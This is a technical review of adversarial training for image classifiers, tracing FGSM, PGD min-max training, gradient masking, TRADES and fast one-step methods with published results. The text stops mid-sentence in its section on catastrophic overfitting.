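# Adversarial Training as Min-Max Optimization, from FGSM to Language Models

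## From one-step to multi-step adversarial training, 2013–2017

Adversarial training trains machine-learning models to resist inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. For each training example, an attack algorithm searches for the most damaging alteration within a set limit. The model then trains on the altered example, paired with the original correct answer. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers between 2013 and 2017 and later applied it to other systems, including language models.

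An image classifier takes an image's pixel values x and returns a score for each possible label. Its output depends on its weights θ, which training adjusts. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x when the correct label is y. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation also yields the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. Anyone who has the weights can therefore work out whether to brighten or darken each pixel to raise the loss. White-box attacks use the weights and gradients, while black-box attacks do not.

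Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network assign an image x a chosen wrong label l. They used a general-purpose optimizer, L-BFGS, to minimize c|r| + L(x + r, l), where L is the network's loss, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. The search succeeded on every image they tried, with changes that people could hardly see, and they named the results adversarial examples. Random noise did far less damage than these changes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Many adversarial examples also fooled networks they weren't made for. Those made for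 one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another with different layer sizes, while larger Gaussian noise caused no errors in that network.

To counter adversarial examples, the same group mixed a constantly refreshed pool of them into the training set. Test error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone. But every adversarial example needed its own L-BFGS search, which made the procedure too slow for wide use.

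Most later work fixes a limit on the change and seeks the worst change within it, rather than the smallest change that fools the network. The limit defines the perturbation set, which contains all the changes the attacker may make. For images, this is usually the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, in which each pixel value may change by at most ε, independently of the others. Pixel values usually range from 0 to 255, and papers that rescale them to between 0 and 1 write a limit of ε = 8 as 8/255 or 0.031.

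### The linearity argument and the one-step attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that roughly linear behaviour and many inputs are enough to make a model vulnerable to small perturbations. Adding a perturbation η to the input of a linear function w · x changes the output by w · η, the sum of wᵢηᵢ over all inputs. If no ηᵢ may exceed ε in size, the attacker can increase the output most by giving each ηᵢ the size ε and the sign of its weight, so that no terms cancel. The output then rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

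A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and ε = 8/255, the worst perturbation shifts the output by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.0314, or about 9.6. If the attacker instead picks +ε or −ε for each input by coin toss, most of the terms cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.1 × 0.0314, or about 0.17. Both perturbations change each input by the same magnitude, but the worst one has about 55 times the typical effect of the random one. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with image size.

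The argument leads straight to an attack. A network's loss is not linear, but near a given image one can approximate it by its tangent:

L(θ, x + η, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + η · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

The gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the perturbation that raises the approximate loss most:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This method, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs one gradient computation, where L-BFGS needed many. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a maxout network, whose units each return the largest of several linear functions. With ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, FGSM made the network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

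The explanation that FGSM works because networks are nearly linear has held up less well than the method itself. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced an algorithm that divides the line between two inputs into the exact segments on which a network is linear. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM counterpart would lie on the same segment. Instead, the lines between them crossed many segments, and for an ordinary MNIST network the median line towards an FGSM example had 1.36 times as many segments per unit length as a line in a random direction. The gradient at the image also differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250% on average. The linear explanation still shows how a tiny perturbation can have a large effect, because many small aligned changes add up. But a single gradient computed at the starting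 image is a poor guide to the loss further away, which is a reason to recompute it along the way.

For training, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on the clean image and the loss on its attacked version:

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y), with α = 0.5

They recomputed the attack throughout training so that the examples always targeted the current weights. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation, which reduces the margin on every example by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The effect resembles an ordinary penalty on large weights, but it is inside the loss, so it fades once the classifier is confidently right.

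On MNIST, adversarial training reduced error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also reduced clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network. Control networks trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified most FGSM examples, with error rates of 86.2% for random ±ε changes and 90.4% for uniform noise. The coin-toss calculation predicts this result, since random noise almost never points in a harmful direction and a network learns little from it.

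The 17.9% is a result against FGSM, though, the same attack that supplied the training examples.

### Passing the one-step test without being robust

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They trained a large network, Inception v3, on batches in which half the images were adversarial examples. Strangely, when they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network was more accurate on images attacked at ε = 8 (88.7%) than on clean images (76.6%).

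Their explanation is that FGSM computes its gradient from the true label. The perturbation is therefore a simple, predictable function of that label, and the network can learn to infer the label from it. They called this label leaking. It disappeared when they switched to a one-step attack that pushes the image towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, without using the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on adversarial images at ε = 8, which looks like real robustness.

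Kurakin and colleagues also ran a multi-step version of the least-likely attack, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. The adversarially trained network's accuracy at ε = 8 fell to 3.0%, barely above the 1.8% of a network with no adversarial training. Label leaking was therefore only one way a network could do well on one-step tests and remain fragile. Training on multi-step examples did not help, and the team suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

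In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) attributed the weakness of one-step adversarial training to gradient masking, in which the network learns a loss surface so curved near each image that one-step attacks miss the perturbations that would fool it. They proposed taking some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network being trained cannot affect. On ImageNet at ε = 16, this cut the worst error under transferred black-box attacks from 34.5% to 27.0% for their best architecture, but white-box multi-step attacks still defeated it.

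### The min-max problem and PGD training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began from the guarantee they wanted instead of from a particular attack. With S for the perturbation set and E for the average over the data, they stated the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Problems of this form have a long history in statistics and robust optimization. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on that image, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. FGSM training roughly approximates the inner problem by replacing the loss with a linear approximation.

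Their own attempt was projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats the signed step of FGSM at a smaller size α and returns to the perturbation set after each step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here Π is the projection onto the ball around the original image. Kurakin and colleagues had used nearly the same attack, but started it at the image itself. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, Mądry's group used ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps. One round of training then runs as follows.

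1. Random start. The program adds a random amount between −8 and +8 to every pixel value. Say that a value of 120 becomes 125.
2. Signed gradient step. With the weights frozen, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. If that direction is upwards, 125 becomes 127.
3. Projection. It moves any value that has left the ball back to the edge. A second upward step would bring the pixel to 129, which is 9 away from the original, so it returns to 128. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the attack has taken seven steps.
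4. Weight update. The program now freezes the attacked images, computes the gradient of the loss on them with respect to the weights, and moves the weights to lower that loss.

The training loss uses only adversarial images, whereas the mixed loss of 2014 also included clean ones. Each update needs seven additional gradient computations, which later work tried to reduce. The attack starts from a new random point each time an image is reused.

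### How well PGD solves the inner problem

The loss has many local maxima as a function of the perturbation, and gradient steps climb only toward the nearest one. In principle, PGD could therefore find a perturbation with much lower loss than the worst one, and the network would then train against weak attacks, as with FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues took a few test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the ball around each, continuing every run until the loss levelled off. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, yet their final losses were close together, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher losses, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

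Agreement between runs of one search method cannot rule out a higher maximum that the method rarely reaches, but for small networks this can be checked. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used a formal solver to find the provably closest adversarial examples on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. It compared them with the examples found by a strong multi-step attack that, unlike PGD, directly minimizes the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ measure, the attack's examples were within about 12% of the optimum on average, which supports the conjecture. In many individual cases, however, the true optimum was 30% or 40% closer. Taking random steps before the descent did not help much, because the gradient at first led away from the best solution. The 100,000 random starts in the restart experiment could therefore agree and still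 all miss a higher maximum.

Results from the same solver were the strongest early evidence for PGD training. In the 35 cases it completed for both networks, PGD training raised the smallest successful distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn this result, but it covers only one tiny network and a handful of digits.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) extended exact checking to networks with more than 100,000 units. It used linear constraints to represent whether any allowed perturbation changes the label, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit that might switch on or off within the ball. Across the networks tested, the solver found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did. The loss PGD reaches therefore sometimes falls short of the inner problem's true maximum,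 so robust accuracy under PGD (the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly) is an upper limit on the true figure.

### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

The outer problem has a difficulty of its own. When the weights change, the worst perturbation changes with them, but the update in step 4 treats the attacked image as fixed. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization. Write φ(θ) for the loss on one image under the worst allowed perturbation. The theorem gives the slope of φ when the weights move in a direction h:

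slope of φ along h = max, over all worst perturbations δ, of h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ, y)

If exactly one perturbation δ maximizes the loss, the worst-case loss φ has an ordinary gradient with respect to the weights, and it equals the gradient of the loss at δ with δ held fixed. The trainer can then ignore how the attacker would respond to a small enough change in the weights.

Mądry's group acknowledged two ways in which adversarial training of real networks violates the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires a loss whose gradient varies continuously with the weights, but common components such as ReLU units, which output max(0, z), have kinks. The group argued that kinks occupy a vanishing share of the space, so training should almost never land on one. The theorem also requires the perturbation that maximizes the loss over the whole allowed set, but PGD finds only a local maximum. The group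 answered that one can shrink the set until this local maximum is the highest point in it, so the update at least makes progress against the adversarial example that PGD found.

The second answer is weaker than it looks. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) presents a version of the theorem that allows non-differentiable points but still requires at least one optimal perturbation. It also gives an example in which a suboptimal perturbation produces an update direction of zero, so training stalls.

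Mądry's group had derived a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers φ, provided that the gradient is not zero. A further gap, in this corollary, went unnoticed for years. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. The slope formula shows that this can happen when two perturbations tie for worst, because a step that lowers the loss on one may raise it on the other, raising the maximum. Their corrected method improved robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10. Yet plain PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalization (a standard rescaling of a network's internal values), and Latorre and colleagues noted that current theory cannot explain why.

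The remaining support is mostly experimental. In Mądry's runs, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily, which is consistent with the updates working.

### Capacity and the first results

Even a good solution to the min-max problem leaves a network vulnerable if the lowest achievable loss is high, and that loss depends on the network's size. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes of radius ε around the data points, not just the points themselves, which can require a much more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues started with a very small MNIST network and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest versions could learn the digits from clean images, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. Larger versions trained successfully, and the loss on attacked images kept falling as size grew. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised the PGD-trained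 network's clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 of the full pixel range, the final adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on clean digits but only 6.4% under the weaker FGSM attack.

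MNIST flatters the method, however. Its pixels are almost all black or white, so a change of 0.3 leaves a dark pixel below the midpoint and a bright one above it. When Mądry's group inspected the trained network, they found that the first layer used just three of its 32 filters, each a simple brightness threshold. Tramèr and colleagues argued that rounding the pixels to black and white gives similar robustness without any adversarial training. (Mądry's group had tried building the learned tricks in by hand, and PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.)

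Colour photographs offer no such shortcut. Mądry and colleagues reported these accuracies for the wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The middle row shows another, extreme case of label leaking. The network scored higher under FGSM than on clean images, but got nothing right under PGD. The PGD-trained network classified nearly half the test images correctly under PGD, which reduced the accuracy of the other two networks to almost zero. PGD training also lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, and robust accuracy still fell from 50.0% to 45.8% when the attack was lengthened from seven steps to twenty. Mądry's group called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". They published their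 code and invited other researchers to attack both networks.

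## Stronger attacks and the cost in clean accuracy, 2018–2019

Outside researchers soon attacked PGD-trained networks, along with many newer defenses. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose papers reported robustness to white-box attacks but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on a form of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues called "obfuscated gradients". This masking came mostly from the design of the defense, whereas the earlier FGSM-trained networks had learned it during training.

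They listed five results that should make a researcher suspect masked gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image entirely, so success should reach 100%.
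- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- Raising ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attack has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally to get its output, but substituted a smooth approximation of the encoding when they computed the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had reportedly reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. The new attack cut this to 30%, well below the accuracy of PGD training without the encoding. The original evaluation had included a warning sign, since a black-box attack lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack did.

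Another defense randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers had called an attack over all the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices at each step of their attack, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

The table gives each defense's accuracy under their attacks. Two of the defenses limit the ℓ2 size of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squared changes) instead of the change to each pixel value.

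| Defense | Data and limit | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, alone | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 5% |
| Input transformations, alone | ImageNet, ℓ2 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ε = 8 | 0% |
| PixelDefend, alone | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 9% |
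| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 4 | 15% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 47% |

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner fully broke six of the seven defenses that masked gradients and partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, where their attack succeeded 45% of the time. The other two defenses were both forms of adversarial training, and their reported results held up. Of these two, only PGD training had originally claimed strong robustness. Its accuracy under attack was 47%, close to the 45.8% that Mądry's group had measured. This doesn't prove that PGD training is robust, but the result carries more weight because the same researchers had broken most of the other defenses.

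Athalye and colleagues had two reservations about PGD training. Earlier work had found adversarial training difficult at ImageNet scale, and training only on ℓ∞ perturbations gave limited robustness to other kinds. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) measured the second problem on CIFAR-10. A network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, but only 16.4% when the attacker could also choose an ℓ1 perturbation, in which the sum of the absolute changes is limited. Training on whichever perturbation did more damage to each image raised the 16.4% to 61.1%, below the 66.2% that would have been possible if the two kinds of robustness did not conflict.

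### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) scaled PGD training to ImageNet, using 53 machines for about six days. Each batch mixed clean and attacked images. At ε = 16, the network classified 3.9% of images correctly under their strongest attack, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier method.

They then added a term to the loss. A classifier's logits are its raw scores for each label, before it converts them into probabilities. Logit pairing penalizes any difference between the logits of a clean image and those of its attacked version:

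J + λ · E[ D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here J is the adversarial training loss, f(x) the vector of logits, D a squared distance, and λ the weight of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues reported that adding the penalty raised accuracy under white-box attack from 3.9% to 27.9%. Their attacks took at most ten steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, downloaded the released model and ran the attack for longer. Increasing the number of steps in the released evaluation code from the default 20 to 100 significantly lowered accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps of standard PGD, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly and gave 98.6% the attacker's chosen label. Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface than in an ordinary network, which the attack needed more steps to cross.

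Kannan's group acknowledged the result but replied that the published figures came from other models, which they had not released. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) raised the fairer objection that Engstrom's group had tested a model trained on clean examples plus the pairing term, whereas the original proposal mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training. They tested that combination on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Adding logit pairing to training on only adversarial examples raised accuracy under 400-step PGD with 100 restarts from 16.3% to 16.5%, but lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%. Pairing helped more in some other settings, but always by far less than first reported.

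Mosbach and colleagues also tested logit squeezing, a related defense that penalizes large logits and needs less computation because it uses no adversarial examples. On MNIST, its accuracy fell from 70.6% under default PGD to 5.0% under PGD with larger steps and 10,000 restarts. With the same change of attack, a PGD-trained network's accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 88.0%. Default PGD could therefore greatly overestimate the robustness of some defenses while being roughly accurate for adversarial training.

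### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

PGD training had held up against stronger attacks, but it had also lowered the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by about eight points. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and constructed a simple classification problem in which they proved that it is.

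Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore use the weak features and beat the 95% accuracy of using the reliable feature alone.

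An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift each weak feature against the label, changing its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature, at +1 or −1, hardly changes.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · δ

The tradeoff arises because some attacked inputs look exactly like clean inputs from the other class. Suppose y = +1, the reliable feature is right, and the attacker has reversed the weak features. This input looks the same as a clean input with y = −1 whose reliable feature is wrong, so a classifier that gets one right must get the other wrong. The first case arises with probability p under attack and the second with probability 1 − p on clean data, so robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean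 error.

With p = 0.95 the ratio is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound allows 95% robust accuracy, which a classifier reaches by using only the reliable feature. More training data would not raise these limits, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

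The argument is sound for this problem, but researchers dispute whether photographs are like it. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the two classes in the example overlap, and measured whether real classes do. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels differ by 54 in at least one pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack with ε = 8 leaves an image within 8 of its own class and at least 46 from any other. A classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible member would therefore be accurate and robust. Three other datasets gave the same result, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images.

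This proves that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every image that a class could contain, and a training set holds only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and perfect clean accuracy is learnable, yet learning to be robust takes more data. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated the objection, writing that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may owe their accuracy to fragile features and will lose some of it when robust training removes those features.

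Yang and colleagues blamed the loss of clean accuracy on the training methods, which generalized poorly. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, helped some methods. But the three most robust methods still reached at most 86.4% clean accuracy, compared with 93.8% for ordinary training.

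Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed how limited data could cause the loss in clean accuracy even when the model class contains a perfect model. They studied linear regression with a fitting procedure that picks the smallest weights consistent with the data. Suppose the true weights on two features are 1 and 0, and the training data carry no information about either. The procedure sets both to 0, so only the first is wrong. If a correctly labelled example is added in which both features equal 1, the weights must sum to 1, and the smallest solution is 0.5 and 0.5. This halves the error on the first weight but creates an error on the second. Overall test error rises if the second feature has more than three times the variance of the first in the test inputs, even though the added example was correctly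 labelled.

Their remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled inputs to keep the robust model's predictions close to those of an ordinary model. They proved that it removes the trade-off in noiseless linear regression. On CIFAR-10, it had lower clean and robust error than adversarial training alone.

The evidence on how the amount of training data affects the loss of clean accuracy is mixed. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that it might vanish with enough data. But Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it as examples became plentiful. Adversarial examples can also raise clean accuracy when that is the aim. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), by Xie, Tan and colleagues, presented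 AdvProp, a method that uses separate batch normalization for clean and adversarial images and gained 0.7 points on ImageNet with a large network.

So the loss of clean accuracy is probably not a fixed property of these image datasets. But no one in this exchange eliminated it on CIFAR-10, and anyone training a robust network in 2019 still had to decide how much of it to accept.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned that decision into an adjustable setting. A classifier fails on an image under attack in one of two ways. Either it is wrong on the clean image already, or it is right but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary, so that some allowed perturbation changes the label. No image falls in both groups, which gives

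robust error = natural error + boundary error

Both terms count mistakes, and a count has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced each with a smooth loss. For natural error they used the ordinary classification loss on the clean image. Boundary error depends on whether a perturbation can change the network's output, so they used the largest difference between its outputs on the clean and perturbed images:

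min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ in S of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

This method, TRADES, uses the correct label y only in the first term. The second term penalizes differences between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed images, whether or not those outputs are correct, so it can also use unlabelled images. The attack is PGD, but it starts a tiny random displacement away from the clean image, because at the clean image the difference between outputs is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

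A small λ gives the second term more weight and favours robustness. In an extreme example from the same work, inputs lie on a line and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows every switch has no natural error, but an attacker can fool it everywhere. One that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES approaches the first classifier as λ grows and the second as λ shrinks towards zero.

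On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, with 20-step PGD as the attack, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Lengthening the attack to 1,000 steps lowered the last figure only to 56.43%, a much smaller drop than for logit pairing. Both losses penalize a difference between outputs on clean and attacked images, but the attack in TRADES maximizes the same difference that training then reduces, while the attack in logit pairing has a separate objective. This may partly explain why TRADES lost less accuracy.

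As robustness rises, each additional point of it requires giving up more clean accuracy. In a smaller network, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2. Going from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. (Later work found that plain PGD training, stopped early, could match TRADES.) *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) proposed a variant called MART, which puts more weight on consistency for images where the network gives the correct label a low probability.

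### What robust networks respond to

If adversarial training makes a network give up weak, fragile features, the change should show in what the network responds to. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other features that people would consider relevant.

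Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with limits far above those used in training, such as ε = 32 on CIFAR-10 instead of 4. With an ordinary network this produced a noisy version of the original picture, while with a robust network it often produced something a person would place in another class. This is further evidence against gradient masking, because following a robust network's gradient leads to a real change in the picture's content. They described these experiments as exploratory.

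The resemblance to human vision is limited. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, published in March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli studied the full set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they called the class's perceptual manifold. To sample the manifold for "cat", they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence in "cat" passed 90%. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the samples varied. For CIFAR-10, the maximum is 3,072, the number of values in each image.

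The estimate was about 3,060 dimensions for an ordinary network and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks had about 250. A second method also found a wide gap, with about 150 dimensions for the most robust networks and 24 for photographs. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues concluded that even these networks confidently accept exponentially more images than people do. They proposed that this causes adversarial examples, because if the "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog is close to it.

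The correlation fits that account but does not show which is the cause. The measured dimension also depends on the sampling method, because samples that start as noise and need only a small change still vary like noise. A high dimension therefore partly reflects how easy the network is to fool. Photographs also represent only part of what people can recognize, which includes drawings and distorted pictures.

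Nearly all the samples look like static, including most of those from robust networks. The search from random noise sometimes ended in a recognizable horse, dog or deer, but only in the most robust networks and only for the classes with the fewest dimensions.

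## Faster training, overfitting and more data, 2019–2026

PGD training is slow because an attack has to finish before each update of the weights. Each attack step runs the images forward through the network and the gradient backward to the pixels, which takes about as much computation as a whole update in ordinary training. With K attack steps and a final pass to update the weights, training takes about K + 1 times as much computation, or eight times as much for Mądry's seven-step attack on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that this training took 5,418 minutes, or nearly four days, compared with 780 minutes for an ordinary network.

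### Free adversarial training

Each backward pass can compute gradients for both the weights and the pixels, but PGD training uses only one of them at a time. Shafahi and colleagues used both in free adversarial training, which updates the weights and moves the perturbation by ε in the direction that raises the loss after each pass. It repeats this m times in a row on the same batch, so that the perturbation gets several steps. The next batch starts from the previous batch's final perturbation. To keep the total number of updates constant, they divided the number of epochs (passes through the training set) by m.

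With m = 8, training took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training. The network classified 86.0% of clean images correctly and 46.3% under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 87.3% and 45.5% for seven-step PGD training. Repeating each batch more often cost clean accuracy, which fell to 83.9% at m = 10. (YOPO, another 2019 method, saved time by cutting redundant calculations from the backward passes, and reached nearly the same robust accuracy as free training on a matched network.)

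### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because each attack started from a nonzero perturbation. They returned to FGSM, which researchers had largely abandoned for training, and added PGD's random start and projection. Each update then needs two passes.

They also borrowed two techniques from competitions to speed up ordinary training. One steadily raises the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and then lowers it, so training needs far fewer epochs. The other does much of the arithmetic at 16-bit precision. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8 with both techniques, on a smaller network than Mądry's. The attack was 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

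| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Their FGSM training matched the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry's group had reported for PGD, but PGD training with the same network and techniques scored 4.6 points higher.

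Most of the speed-up came from changes that help PGD training just as much. Reaching 45% robust accuracy took about 6 minutes with one-step training and 17 with PGD. Mądry's original code, with its larger network and 205 epochs, took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware.

One-step training produced real robustness. On small MNIST networks, an exact solver proved 96.8% of test digits safe at ε = 0.1 after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. On ImageNet at ε = 2, one-step training reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12 hours. Free training took 52 hours to reach 43.3%, though its clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher.

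### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD collapses to about zero, even on the training images, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, traced how it unfolds:

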